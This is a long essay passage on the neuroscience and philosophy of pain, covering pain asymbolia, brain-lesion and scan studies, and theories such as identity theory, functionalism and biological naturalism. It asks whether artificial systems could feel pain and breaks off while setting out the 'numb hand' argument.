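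The evidence from cingulotomy is weaker than patients' remarks about no longer minding their pain suggest. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, point out that the early studies had poor controls and never measured how patients responded to painful stimuli. In a later study, most patients reported mild improvement a year after surgery and brooded less about their pain, but most still had significant pain.

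Only two studies have measured responses to painful heat after cingulotomy. In both, ratings of the heat's intensity and unpleasantness went up. One study involved a patient with schizoaffective disorder who had also had a second brain operation, so it is hard to know what caused the change. Still, neither result is what we would expect if the anterior cingulate cortex produced the unpleasantness of pain. Cingulotomy, like lobotomy, may change how people live with chronic pain without making a burn or a pinprick less unpleasant.

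Some patients given morphine say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, write that emergency room doctors hear this quite often. They add that the effect is brief, difficult to study ethically, and known from reports by people who are very high. Gerrans cites evidence that even the lowest doses maximally suppress activity in the amygdala, the front of the insula and the cingulate cortex. This fits the idea that these areas contribute to unpleasantness, but morphine also acts on the spinal cord, so its effects can't show how much any one area contributes.

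### What the patients have lost

Nikola Grahek made asymbolia well known among his fellow philosophers with his book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2007). He argued that ordinary pain consists of several components that usually occur together, and that patients with asymbolia keep the sensation but lose the unpleasantness and the urge to do something about it. He called what remains a "blunt, fleshless, inert sensation".

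Grahek's account explains why the patients let doctors prick them, but it does not explain the man and the truck. People avoid trucks because they don't want to be injured, and would presumably still do so if pain stopped being unpleasant. Bain notes that even people who have never felt pain try to protect themselves.

Colin Klein, also a philosopher, proposed that these patients have lost a basic concern for their own bodies. In his theory, a pain is a kind of command, such as a command to keep weight off a sprained ankle. Patients with asymbolia still receive the command but no longer care about the body it protects. Klein compares them to someone who hears a policeman shout "Stop or I'll shoot!" without realizing who the policeman is talking to.

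This would make asymbolia an extreme form of depersonalization, a common state in which people feel detached from their own experiences. Gerrans quotes a person with depersonalization who said that pain felt "as if it were somebody else's". Duval and Klein cite an estimate that as many as 70 percent of people have at least one episode of depersonalization, though most of these episodes may not involve pain.

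Bain thinks Klein is right about what patients with asymbolia have lost, but he thinks this loss cannot explain their reaction to pinpricks if the pinpricks still feel unpleasant. In allodynia, a light touch is agonizing, and people pull away even when they know it is harmless, because they want the feeling to stop. If pinpricks felt unpleasant to patients with asymbolia, they should pull away for the same reason.

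His solution is that pain is unpleasant because the person experiences damage to their body as bad for them. Someone who no longer cares about their body would still feel the damage but would not experience it as bad, so the pain would not be unpleasant. This explains both the pinpricks and the truck.

However, the philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont has found a case that is difficult for Bain's solution, and Bain admits that he has no answer to it. In somatoparaphrenia, people feel that one of their limbs does not belong to them. They may stay calm when someone threatens the limb, and some injure it themselves, yet they sometimes feel unpleasant pain in it.

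The disagreement affects what we can conclude from patients who become indifferent to pain after a stroke in the insula. If Grahek is right, the damage directly removed the unpleasantness of pain. If Klein or Bain is right, it removed a general concern for the body, and indifference to pain is one result.

### Doubts that it is pain

Griffith and Kind argue that the case reports do not establish that patients with asymbolia feel pain. When Schilder and Stengel asked their patient whether a prick on the hand had hurt, she said it had, but that she didn't know what it was. She touched her chest and said that perhaps her heart hurt. In a second paper, from 1931, they described ten patients, two of whom remembered the doctors inflicting the pain but said they had not felt it. Two patients in a 1948 report by Jack Rubins and Emanuel Friedman repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it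 drew blood.

Many of the patients also had trouble with language. Some had sensory aphasia, an inability to understand speech or writing after brain damage. In five of the ten patients from 1931, the asymbolia cleared up as the aphasia did. If a patient has difficulty understanding the question "Does it hurt?", the answer is weak evidence of whether the patient feels pain.

Griffith and Kind also think Grahek contradicts himself. He says that pain has several components and that asymbolia lacks some of them, yet he still calls asymbolia pain. If every pain must have all the components, then the sensation by itself isn't pain, just as a wheel by itself isn't a bicycle.

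Griffith and Kind conclude that asymbolia is probably a symptom of several different conditions. They compare it to muteness, which can result from brain damage or from losing the larynx. Two mute people need not have much else in common, and they suspect the same is true of two people with asymbolia, even if both smile when pricked with a pin.

In their reply, Duval and Klein accept that the charge of contradiction holds if every pain must have all the components. But many categories allow exceptions. Nearly all humans have kidneys, yet a person who has lost both and lives on dialysis is still human. Pain could likewise typically have both a sensation and unpleasantness, while a few pains lack one of them.

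This answers the charge of contradiction, but it leaves open what the patients feel.

Duval and Klein argue that the small number of case reports is no objection, because one rigorously documented patient is enough to show that a person can lose one ability and keep another. The insula lies close to language areas, so a large stroke will often damage both, but a few patients have had asymbolia without aphasia. People whose experience of pain has changed might also struggle to describe it. Duval and Klein suggest that doctors should not have diagnosed asymbolia in patients who never call anything painful.

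If doctors follow that last suggestion and leave out everyone who denies being in pain, the remaining patients will all say that they feel pain, whatever the condition is really like. A better test would be whether patients without aphasia start to call a stimulus painful at the same strength as healthy people do. The shock thresholds come closest to this test, but they cover only three patients.

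Even if the sensation isn't pain by the IASP's definition, the patients might still feel the same burning or stabbing as other people.

### Unpleasantness without a clear sensation

The main candidate for the opposite case is a 57-year-old man described in *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (Ploner, Freund and Schnitzler, 1999). A stroke had damaged the right side of his brain just behind the central groove, where the somatosensory cortex lies. After examining him and stimulating his skin with a laser, the researchers reported that he had lost first pain and the sensory part of pain but could still find a stimulus unpleasant. They concluded that both losses came from damage to the pathway through the lateral thalamus to the somatosensory cortex.

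Duval and Klein say that many people are unconvinced by the case and think the man had a pain that he could not locate well. A stomach ache can also be hard to locate, but it is still a sensation. With only one patient, that explanation is difficult to rule out.

Gerrans describes another argument for the opposite case, based on chronic pain. Some kinds of chronic pain come with altered activity only in brain areas researchers associate with emotion, not in the sensory areas. But a person with chronic back pain feels it in their back, so the sensation is still present.

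Without a convincing case of someone who feels the unpleasantness of pain but not the sensation, asymbolia is only half of a double dissociation. Brain damage might just disrupt unpleasantness more easily than sensation.

### A man without an insula, anterior cingulate or amygdala

When a man known as Roger was 28, a herpes infection of the brain destroyed 90 percent of his insula, 99 percent of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala, on both sides. These are the areas researchers most often connect with the unpleasantness of pain. The infection left him with severe amnesia, but his intelligence and language were normal. Feinstein and colleagues tested him when he was 55.

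On each of four days, Roger put a hand into water at 0 °C and kept it there for as long as he could. Before each cold trial, he put the same hand into warm water. A curtain hid the tank, and nobody told him which temperature to expect. He rated the intensity of the pain in two of the cold trials and its unpleasantness in the other two. The researchers repeated the instructions every 30 seconds because he had amnesia.

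Roger's ratings reached the maximum of 10 in three of the cold trials and 8.7 in the fourth, but stayed at or near zero in warm water. He took his hand out of the cold water after an average of 87 seconds, while 29 healthy men averaged 185 seconds. His heart rate rose, his face showed pain, and in one trial he shouted, "I want it out!" He also understood the difference between pain and being bothered by it. When the interviewer asked for an example of something painful that didn't bother him, he mentioned pricking his finger to test his blood for diabetes.

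The neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that asymbolia occurs when damage to the insula cuts the connection between the sensory cortex and the amygdala. Roger has no amygdala and almost no insula, so if Geschwind was right, the cold water should not have bothered him.

However, Roger's brain had had 27 years to reorganize, whereas Berthier and colleagues tested patients soon after their strokes. Feinstein and colleagues reply that if other areas can take over, the lost areas were never necessary. But these areas, like the spinothalamic tract, might be necessary until the brain has had time to adapt.

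Losing the amygdala does not always abolish pain, because Roger lost his and still felt pain. But *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* describes another patient, H.M., who did not find even the strongest heat in a test painful after his amygdala and nearby tissue were removed to treat epilepsy. Feinstein and colleagues note that damaged nerves outside his brain may have dulled his sense of heat.

Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the areas Roger lost normally help to keep pain under control, because he reacted more strongly than the healthy men he was compared with. This is possible, but those men were 29 on average, and one patient is not enough to show that the damage made his pain worse.

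It is also unclear which areas Roger uses to feel pain. His brainstem, thalamus and primary somatosensory cortex were largely intact, as was some tissue just above the anterior cingulate cortex. The researchers tried to scan his brain during painful stimulation, but he moved too much for the scans to be usable.

### Scans of people who cannot feel pain

The "pain matrix" is researchers' name for the brain areas that usually become active when something hurts, including the thalamus, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Some researchers have proposed using this activity to test painkillers, or even as evidence in court that someone is in pain.

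Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, tested whether the same activity could occur without pain. They scanned two people born unable to feel pain because they lack working Nav1.7, and four healthy people of similar age. During the scans, they pressed a fine, stiff tip into the back of each person's right hand 24 times, for a second each time. The participants rated how strong the sensation was and how much it hurt, both from 0 to 10.

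Both groups rated the sensation about equally strong, with averages of 4.6 for the people without Nav1.7 and 4.4 for the healthy people. Only the healthy people found it painful, with an average pain rating of 3.2. Brain activity did not differ detectably between the groups, either across the whole pain matrix or in the thalamus, the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex or the secondary somatosensory cortex.

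The neuroscientist Tor Wager objects in Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain* that Salomons and colleagues did not isolate the brain activity related to pain. A sharp jab also grabs attention and feels like pressure, and pain might add only a little to the activity caused by attention and pressure. He says they should have made the stimulus stronger in steps and measured how much activity rose as it became more painful for the healthy people, so that they could compare this with the rise in the people who felt no pain.

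Wager accepts that the areas may not be specific to pain, but he thinks certain patterns of activity within them are. In 2013 his group reported different patterns for physical pain and the pain of social rejection. Salomons and colleagues argue that reported links between brain scans and pain have mostly relied on activity that is not specific to pain. Iannetti adds that a response can often track how much something hurts without being a response to pain. These are reasonable doubts about reading pain from a scan, but they do not address Wager's complaint about the experiment's design.

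The sample was also tiny, with two people in one group and four in the other. The group averages would have to differ by about 2.4 standard deviations to be significant on a standard test, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference. André Mouraux, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told Scientific American that he would be more cautious if this were the only evidence. But in 2011 his own group had found that painful and painless stimuli produced similar activity in healthy people.

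McDermott and colleagues did find less activity in a man without Nav1.7, but this may be because of the stimulus they used. The people Salomons and colleagues tested felt the jab as strongly as anyone else, whereas McDermott and colleagues used heat, and very little signal from it may have reached the man's brain.

Attempts to find a single area for pain have met similar objections. In 2015 a group at Oxford claimed that part of the back of the insula was the brain's "ouch center", but researchers later found that it also responds to painless stimuli. The same year, a group in California claimed that part of the anterior cingulate cortex responded selectively to pain. But that area is also active when people concentrate or hold something in memory, so activity there doesn't show that a person is in pain.

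### Brain damage that causes pain

Damage to brain areas involved in pain can also cause pain. Feinstein and colleagues cite patients who developed severe, lasting pain after damage to the back of the insula and the neighboring cortex. *Lesions Limited to the Human Thalamic Principal Somatosensory Nucleus* (Kim, Greenspan and colleagues, 2007) links small areas of damage in the main touch region of the thalamus to pain and to loss of the ability to feel cold.

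Strokes in the brainstem can also cause pain. *Contributions of neuroimaging in central poststroke pain* cites a study of 63 people who had strokes in the side of the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, and 25 percent of them developed pain. This pain is often severe and felt in the face.

If someone develops pain after a stroke, that pain cannot depend on the tissue the stroke destroyed. It may come from surviving areas that the damage has disturbed, which can be far from the stroke itself. *Changes in the Brain Metabolism Associated with Central Post-Stroke Pain* reports on people with strokes in the pons, the middle part of the brainstem. The intensity of their pain was related to metabolism in two areas of the cortex, one involved in planning movement and the other in combining information from several senses. The study does not show whether changes in these areas caused the pain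 or resulted from it.

### Pain in the brainstem

Baron and Devor (2022), in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem*, propose that the experience of pain arises below the cortex, perhaps in the brainstem. This is compatible with Devor's peripheral account of phantom pain, which only concerns where the signal starts.

Their first argument is that stimulating the cortex electrically almost never causes pain. Stimulating the visual cortex can make a person see flashes, and stimulating the somatosensory cortex can make the skin tingle. If the cortex produced pain, we might expect stimulation to hurt somewhere. The exceptions are mostly in and around the back of the insula, where stimulation sometimes causes pain.

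Epilepsy provides a second argument. Many seizures begin with an aura, an experience caused by abnormal activity in part of the cortex. The aura may be a smell, a flash of light or a tingling, but it is rarely painful.

Baron and Devor also point to people who still feel pain after damage to the cortex. No single site in the cortex has turned out to be both necessary and sufficient for pain. Roger felt pain without most of his insula and anterior cingulate cortex, and phantom pain has returned after surgeons removed the somatosensory cortex. Salomons and colleagues scanned people who felt no pain but had activity in several of the areas that are usually active during pain.

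However, these findings also fit the view of Basbaum and colleagues that pain comes from a distributed group of areas working together. If so, stimulating one area might not cause pain, and destroying one might not prevent it. If patients with asymbolia really no longer find pain unpleasant, their condition also suggests that the cortex does more than pass information to the brainstem. Baron and Devor could reply that the cortex influences a process in the brainstem, but their theory would then need to explain how damage to the cortex can suppress that process so thoroughly.

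Baron, Minert and Devor (2025) suggest in *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* that pain was the first conscious experience, and that the cortex later supplied more detailed information to the circuits that produced it. Recognizing a face takes a lot of processing, but the message of pain, to fight or flee, is already available at the first synapse in the central nervous system. But the message does not have to be felt where it first becomes available. After a complete spinal cord injury, a person does not feel a burn on the foot, even though signals from it still cross that first synapse.

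Brain scans are unlikely to show which parts of the brain pain needs. *Trigeminal nociceptive somatotopy across brainstem and cortex and their functional interactions* reports that painful stimulation of the face activates a broad network in both the brainstem and the cortex. Studying people with brain damage is also difficult, because extensive damage to the brainstem can put a person in a coma, which removes all experience, not just pain. Someone with a working brainstem but no working cortex might cry out when hurt, but they could not tell anyone what they felt.

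## What "hardware" and "programming" mean for pain

The clinical evidence concerns which parts of the nervous system people need to feel pain. Someone who says that pain depends on hardware may mean only that people need those parts, or may mean that only living nerve cells could ever produce pain. People use the word "hardware" to make at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

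| Claim | For an engine | For pain |
|---|---|---|
| It needs some physical system | A drawing of an engine can't move a car | Nothing hurts unless something physical is going on |
| It needs certain parts | A gasoline engine won't start without spark plugs | A burn doesn't hurt if the route from hand to brain is broken |
| It needs a certain organization | The engine has to compress the fuel and air before the spark | The parts have to affect one another in the right way |
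| It needs a certain material | The block has to be iron | The parts have to be living neurons |

Each claim can be true of an engine while the next is false. A car needs some physical machine to move it, but that machine doesn't need spark plugs, since a diesel engine has none. A four-cylinder gasoline engine does need its spark plugs, but they can fire in more than one order. Any such engine has to compress the fuel and air before the spark, but its block can be aluminum or iron.

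Material can still matter indirectly. An engine block can't be made of wax, because it would melt, but any material that withstood the heat and pressure would work. Living neurons might be necessary for pain in the same way, because they do something other materials can't.

The claim that pain depends on programming is closest to the claim that it depends on organization. A program printed on paper does nothing. When a machine runs it, the program becomes an organization of physical events, in which a voltage in one place changes a voltage in another. So people who make this claim still think pain needs hardware, but they deny that the hardware has to be made of any particular material.

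### Features of the mind that resist programming

Dennett (1978) explains that early researchers in artificial intelligence had succeeded with abilities to perform tasks but had made false starts with feelings. The philosopher Keith Gunderson called these abilities program-receptive, because better programs could supply them, and called features such as pain program-resistant. Getting a machine to feel pain, if it were possible at all, would take "new sorts of hardware".

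Gunderson did not claim that machines can think but never feel. His distinction also doesn't specify what would be new about the hardware, which could be living tissue or a chip whose parts influence one another as neurons do.

The historical pattern is weak evidence because a programmer can tell whether a chess program wins, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a program feels anything, so a success with pain might go unrecognized. Still, the pattern has continued. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) write in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* that AI systems are rapidly acquiring language, vision and memory. Scientists broadly agree that these systems are not conscious, but they agree much less about why.

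### Pain as a brain state

According to identity theory, each kind of mental state is one kind of brain state. J. J. C. Smart's *Sensations and brain processes* defends the theory mainly on grounds of simplicity. Science seemed on its way to explaining everything about organisms, even human behavior, through physics and chemistry. Consciousness was the one apparent exception, and Smart thought it more reasonable to identify sensations with brain processes than to assume that something nonphysical exists just to account for them.

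Identity theorists often compare their claim with the discovery that water is H2O, as Lewis (1972) notes in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*. Water and H2O are the same substance, so H2O neither accompanies water nor produces it. People knew this substance as water before they knew it as H2O.

Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, rejects identity theory but shows that one obvious objection to it fails, namely that people knew about pain long before they knew about neurons. You can know that a stove is hot without knowing that molecules exist, but temperature is still the average energy of moving molecules. Putnam also explains why an identity theorist claims that pain is a certain brain state, not just that the two always occur together. If they were merely correlated, we could ask why one accompanies the other, but if they are the same thing, that question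 is as pointless as asking why light accompanies electromagnetic radiation.

Identity theory also easily explains how pain can have effects. A brain state can make the muscles pull a hand off a stove, so if the pain is that brain state, the pain can do so too.

Philosophers usually illustrate the brain-state theory with the slogan "pain is C-fiber firing", where "C-fiber firing" has always stood for whatever brain state scientists would eventually find. Taken literally, the slogan is false, since C fibers end in the spinal cord and can fire without causing clear pain. Putnam says that philosophers have long offered "schemata for hypotheses" instead of finished hypotheses, and he thinks the brain-state theory is at least as vague as his own alternative.

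Scientists have still not identified the brain state that identity theory equates with pain. If Basbaum and colleagues are right that pain comes from a distributed group of brain areas, that state may be a pattern of activity across much of the brain. This is compatible with identity theory, but it raises the question of whether something other than a brain could have the same pattern.

The identity theorist van Rysewyk proposes in *Robot Pain* that a robot's pain would be identical to a specific state of its circuits. Human pain and robot pain would then be different kinds of physical state, and he would have to explain why both count as pain. The natural answer is the functionalist's, that both do the same job.

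### Pain as a role

According to functionalism, a state is pain because of its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, whatever it is made of. Putnam models an organism as a "probabilistic automaton", a system with a set of possible states and a table of probabilities. For each state and combination of sensory inputs, the table gives the chances of each next state and each movement. It doesn't specify what the organism is made of, so two physically different organisms could have the same table.

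Putnam hypothesizes that an organism can feel pain if it has the right kind of table, and that it is in pain when, and only when, it receives certain kinds of input. He suggests that these inputs come from "pain sensors", organs that normally signal damage, dangerous heat or dangerous pressure. The organism would also have to learn from experience and rank these inputs very low among its preferences. Putnam adds that no part of the organism may have this kind of organization by itself, so that a swarm of bees does not count as a single creature in pain.

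Putnam's main argument against identity theory is that its defenders have to find a physical and chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. The same state would have to occur in any extraterrestrial that feels pain. Putnam admits that such a state could exist. Octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells, so evolution might have produced the same pain state more than once. But identity theory covers every mental state, and he thinks a single exception would refute it. If hunger were one physical state in a mammal and another in an octopus, hunger could not be identical to either one. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realizability.

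The argument requires creatures that share our mental states but differ from us physically. Putnam says that octopuses "certainly feel pain", but another philosopher, William Robinson, considers this an open question in a comment on the National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines*. Octopuses pull back from things that damage them and avoid those things afterward, but Robinson would be much more willing to say that they have pains like his if their brains turned out to resemble ours in the relevant respects. Pulling back is weak evidence of pain by itself, because the leg of someone with a complete spinal cord injury also pulls back. Learning to avoid harm is better evidence, though the man without Nav1.7 who feels tingling instead of pain also learned to do so.

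In the essay that Robinson was answering, the philosopher William Lycan gives another argument for functionalism. He imagines Harry, an android who behaves like a person in every situation and whose internal flow of information parallels ours. We usually judge whether other people are in pain from their behavior, and we would have the same evidence about Harry. Anyone who denies that Harry feels anything therefore has to explain why that evidence fails in his case. Lycan argues that Harry's having been built in a workshop can't be the reason, because a human being whom scientists assembled cell by cell would presumably feel pain.

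Robinson replies that Lycan leaves out some of our evidence: other people are built like us, and similar causes tend to have similar effects. This is a good reason to be more confident that a neighbor has feelings than that Harry does, but it isn't evidence that Harry feels nothing.

Some patients are a greater problem for Putnam's original version than Harry is for Putnam's critics. Melzack and Loeser's patients still had pain in their legs after surgeons had removed segments of their spinal cords, so damage sensors in the legs could not send signals through the cord to the brain. Putnam could say that overactive cells above the gap supply the inputs instead. Because he offered his hypothesis only as an outline, he could also drop the idea that pain always needs a current input. Pain would then be the state that damage normally causes, and it could sometimes occur without damage.

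### Lewis's madman and Martian

The word "normally" is central to David Lewis's attempt to combine functionalism with identity theory. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", he imagines a madman whose pain comes from exercise. The pain turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no wish to stop it. Lewis also imagines a Martian who reacts to injury as we do but whose body works by hydraulics instead of neurons. Lewis thought a good theory should allow that both could be in pain. Simple functionalism excludes the madman because his state has the wrong causes and effects, while simple identity theory excludes the Martian because he has no neurons.

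Lewis's solution is to separate the role of pain from the physical state that fills it. In humans, some brain state typically results from injury and leads to distress and avoidance, and that brain state is human pain. In Martians, a hydraulic state fills the role. The madman is in pain because he is in the brain state that fills the role in other people, even though that state doesn't fill the role in him.

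For this to work, Lewis has to say which population a creature belongs to. Ideally the population would be ours, the creature would belong to it and be typical of it, and it would be a natural group such as a species. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) that a mad Martian should also be able to feel pain. It isn't one of us and isn't typical of its own kind, so membership in a natural group has to be enough.

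Schwitzgebel objects that, on Lewis's theory, whether someone is in pain depends on other people. Suppose a state fills the role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in one man and a few others. The theory implies that the man is in pain when he is in that state. If somebody killed everyone in whom the state fills the role of pain, the man would become typical, and his pain would turn into hunger without any change inside him. This is hard to believe, and it is a serious drawback of the way Lewis's theory includes the madman.

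Of all real patients, people with pain asymbolia most resemble Lewis's madman, since they say that a pinprick hurts but make little effort to avoid it. They are less strange than he is, because their pain still has its usual cause and still leads them to report it. A functionalist can accept that they are in pain if pain needs only most of its usual causes and effects, but not if it must make a person want it to stop.

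Lewis's theory seems to handle asymbolia better, since it allows a person to be in pain without pain's usual effects. But it counts a patient as being in pain only if they are in the brain state that fills the role of pain in other people, and these patients have had strokes. If that state normally includes activity in the insula, they may no longer be capable of it. If it occurs elsewhere in the brain, they may still be in that state but not react to it. We therefore can't clearly determine from Lewis's theory whether these patients are in pain until scientists know which brain state human pain is.

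In the final section of the essay, Lewis denies that his theory leaves out how pain feels. He insists that pain is a feeling and that a theory of what pain is must also be a theory of how it feels. The philosopher Frank Jackson's challenge is harder to meet. However much science you learn, you will not know what Vegemite tastes like until you have tasted it, so science seems to leave out a fact. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, replies that tasting Vegemite gives you abilities instead of information. You can now recognize the taste, imagine it and predict whether you would want more.

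Danziger's work on people born unable to feel pain fits this reply fairly well. These people had plenty of information about pain, but they had trouble judging injuries when the victim didn't react, which suggests that they lacked the ability to imagine pain. However, Jackson could say that they can't imagine pain because they don't know some fact about it, and the experiment can't rule that out.

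### Pain as a power of living brains

John Searle argued that consciousness depends on causal powers of living brains that running a program does not supply, a view called biological naturalism. In his best-known argument, the Chinese room, someone who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for exchanging Chinese symbols and gives sensible answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols, which is all a program does, isn't enough for understanding. Biological naturalists think a computer could similarly simulate a brain in pain without producing any pain, just as it can simulate a hurricane without getting anything wet.

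In another comment on Lycan's essay, the philosopher Douglas Long argues that life matters to pain because pain makes sense only against a background of needs. Living things need food and water, and injury threatens them. A robot searching for rocks on Mars has no interest in the rocks, and someone could make it act hurt when burned even though it wants to protect nothing. Ma and Kanai write in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) that Anil Seth's 2025 restatement also connects consciousness with life, through metabolism and the way organisms maintain themselves.

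Asymbolia gives this argument some support. If Bain is right that the patients' pain is no longer unpleasant because they have stopped caring about their bodies, pain may hurt only a creature that has a stake in its own survival. But the patients' hearts beat and their cells use energy as before, so being alive is not enough to make a creature care about its body. Whatever they have lost depends on how a healthy brain works, and a functionalist can say that another material could work the same way.

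Lycan thinks a machine could also regulate itself, grow and reproduce. He accepts that a machine probably couldn't metabolize or be made of protein, but he asks why either should matter to whether it feels anything, a question biological naturalists need to answer.

Klatzmann and Doerig think the answer has to concern what living matter does. They divide biological naturalism into two types. According to Type A, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still not be conscious, because it is made of the wrong stuff. They compare this with an AND gate, which gives an output only when both of its inputs are on. An engineer can build one from wires or water pipes, and it works the same either way. A Type A theorist thinks a difference like that between wires and pipes could determine whether something is conscious.

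Klatzmann and Doerig argue that nobody could test Type A, because experiments on consciousness ultimately rely on what people say and do, and the machine would say and do the same things as the brain. This is a fair objection, but an untestable claim can still be true. Functionalists who say the machine *would* be conscious face the same difficulty, since its reports would be the same whether or not it felt anything.

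According to Type B, living matter can process information in ways that nothing else can. This is testable, but Klatzmann and Doerig want its supporters to show that whichever biological feature they choose is unique to living things and matters for consciousness. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their branches, but nobody has shown that an artificial device couldn't combine signals in the same way.

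Pain might also depend on the continuous activity of the brain. Voltages in a neuron can take any value, while a digital computer has to round them off, and in a chaotic system even a tiny rounding error can grow quickly. Klatzmann and Doerig reply that the weather is chaotic too, and that although a computer can't reproduce its exact course for long, it can still capture the speed of a hurricane and how the storm forms. Their example shows that rounding doesn't always matter, but not that this is true for pain. Meteorologists know which features of a storm they want to capture, whereas nobody knows which features of brain activity produce pain.

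There may also be a mundane explanation for why every creature we know to feel pain is made of carbon. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that carbon forms stronger bonds than silicon and that burning it produces a gas. Burning silicon produces sand, which a silicon copy of a person breathing oxygen would have to exhale. Carbon may be a good material for building animals, as metal is for engines, without contributing anything of its own to pain.

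### Would a rock be in pain?

In *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain* (2009), the computer scientist Mark Bishop argues that if running a program were enough for conscious experience, almost any physical object would have it. He bases the argument on a book in which Putnam turned against functionalism.

A counter that runs from 1 to 6 can match a device that cycles through three states, A, B and C. If we label the counts 1 and 4 as A, 2 and 5 as B, and 3 and 6 as C, the counter goes through A, B, C, A, B, C. Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock could replace the counter. Outside gravity and radiation keep changing the rock slightly, so its complete physical state is never the same twice. Anyone can label its successive states just as they would the counts.

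A robot is more complicated, because its next state depends on what its sensors detect. But suppose we record everything its sensors detect for one minute while someone burns its hand. With that input, the program can go through only one sequence of states. We can label the rock's states during some other minute with the same sequence. Bishop argues that if going through the sequence put the robot in pain, it put the rock in pain too. (His example is a robot seeing red, but he means the argument to cover every experience.) Since he doesn't believe that rocks have experiences, he concludes that the program did not give the robot any.

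The philosopher David Chalmers objects that the rock matches only the sequence of states that actually occurred. If nobody had burned the robot, its program would have done something else, but the rock would not have changed to match. In Chalmers's stricter sense, a system runs a program only if it matches what the program would do for every possible input and how the parts of each state affect the next. He calculated that even a trivial program, run for a few steps, would require a system with more states than there are atoms in the known universe. A rock therefore does not run the robot's program in this sense.

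Bishop replies that things the robot might have done can't affect what it feels. Bishop imagines deleting, one at a time, the instructions the robot would have followed if its input had been different. The robot never reaches those instructions during that minute, so Bishop thinks its experience should stay the same. After the last deletion, only a fixed sequence remains, and the rock can match that.

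The cognitive scientist Ron Chrisley noticed a gap in this reply. Each deletion also removes a test that the robot did carry out, in which the program checked its input and chose what to do, so the robot's physical activity changes after all. Bishop answers that compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, often remove tests whose results can never vary. If such tests mattered to a robot's experience, that experience could depend on which compiler the engineer had used, which Bishop considers absurd.

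The idea that a compiler could change a robot's pain is less absurd than Bishop suggests. If pain depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, anything that changes those effects might change the pain, including a compiler. Even if Bishop is right about unused instructions, a robot without them still differs from a rock, because the contents of one part of its memory still determine what appears in another. The rock's states match the program only because someone labeled them that way.

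Bishop argues that all computation depends on labels like this. For example, a gate that puts out 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts computes AND if 5 volts means "true", but OR if 0 volts means "true". Ma and Kanai describe a similar argument by Lerchner (2026), who says that one pattern of voltages could represent Beethoven's Fifth or stock prices, depending on who reads it. Lerchner concludes that computation presupposes a conscious reader and so can't produce consciousness.

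Ma and Kanai accept that the reader can choose the labels. But the gate responds to each pair of voltages in the same way under either label, and a functionalist can say that experience depends on responses like these. Ma and Kanai propose to identify such organization by intervening on the system. Changing a voltage in a circuit changes later voltages in a systematic way, but if you disturb the rock, you can't use the labels to predict what will happen next. Similarly, when doctors block a nerve with lidocaine and the pain stops, they learn that the nerve was contributing to the pain, however its signals are labeled.

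This answers Bishop, but it also limits what a functionalist can claim. Producing the right answers is no longer enough, because a system that looks up each answer in a long list could give the same answers as a brain but be organized very differently inside. For pain, the physical parts have to affect one another in the right pattern, which is a claim about hardware even though it doesn't specify the material. Ma and Kanai also claim only that their requirements are necessary for consciousness, not that they are sufficient.

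### Artificial pain if functionalism is false

Even if Searle is right that running a program isn't enough for pain, an artificial device might still feel it. Campero and colleagues separate objections to functionalism from objections to consciousness in digital machines, because a person can accept either without the other. For example, some theorists think consciousness depends on electromagnetic fields in the brain. If they are right, running a program would not be enough, but a device with no living cells might produce the right fields. Conversely, a functionalist might think the right processing has to be continuous, and so deny that a digital computer could feel pain.

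Klatzmann and Doerig add that functionalism and biological naturalism could both be false, because consciousness might depend on physical properties that no program captures and that are not unique to living things. Refuting one view therefore does not establish the other.

Dennett sees one respectable way to argue that feeling pain requires organic tissue. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, he writes that engineers can in principle reproduce the powers of organic compounds in other materials, but that those materials might never be as fast and compact as living tissue. He thinks this is unlikely. If it were true, building a robot that feels pain would be like building an engine out of wax, because the materials would be unsuitable.

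The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) suggests that the best chance of giving a robot real sensations would be to make its electronic parts reproduce the patterns of activity in our neurons. Robinson also recommends building in the causes of experience, not just the behavior. He rejects the idea that a robot can't feel pain because it isn't alive or isn't made of protein. But nobody yet knows which patterns cause pain in people, so an engineer would not know which ones to copy.

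## Does lost pain show that pain needs particular hardware?

Nobody has built a robot that demonstrably feels pain, and nobody has a test that would detect it. The argument from the numb hand tries to settle the matter using human patients instead. Written out in full, it has six steps:

1. After nerve damage, the injury remains.
2. The person feels no pain from it.
3. So injury alone is not enough for pain, and a working pathway is needed.
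4. What the person lost is hardware, not programming.
5. So pain needs that kind of hardware.
6. So no program running on other hardware can feel pain.

### Injury without pain

The first two steps are true of most numb patients. The exceptions are people whose nerve damage itself causes pain, like the man who had constant sharp pain in a cheek where he could not feel a pinprick. Step 2 must therefore refer only to pain from the new injury.

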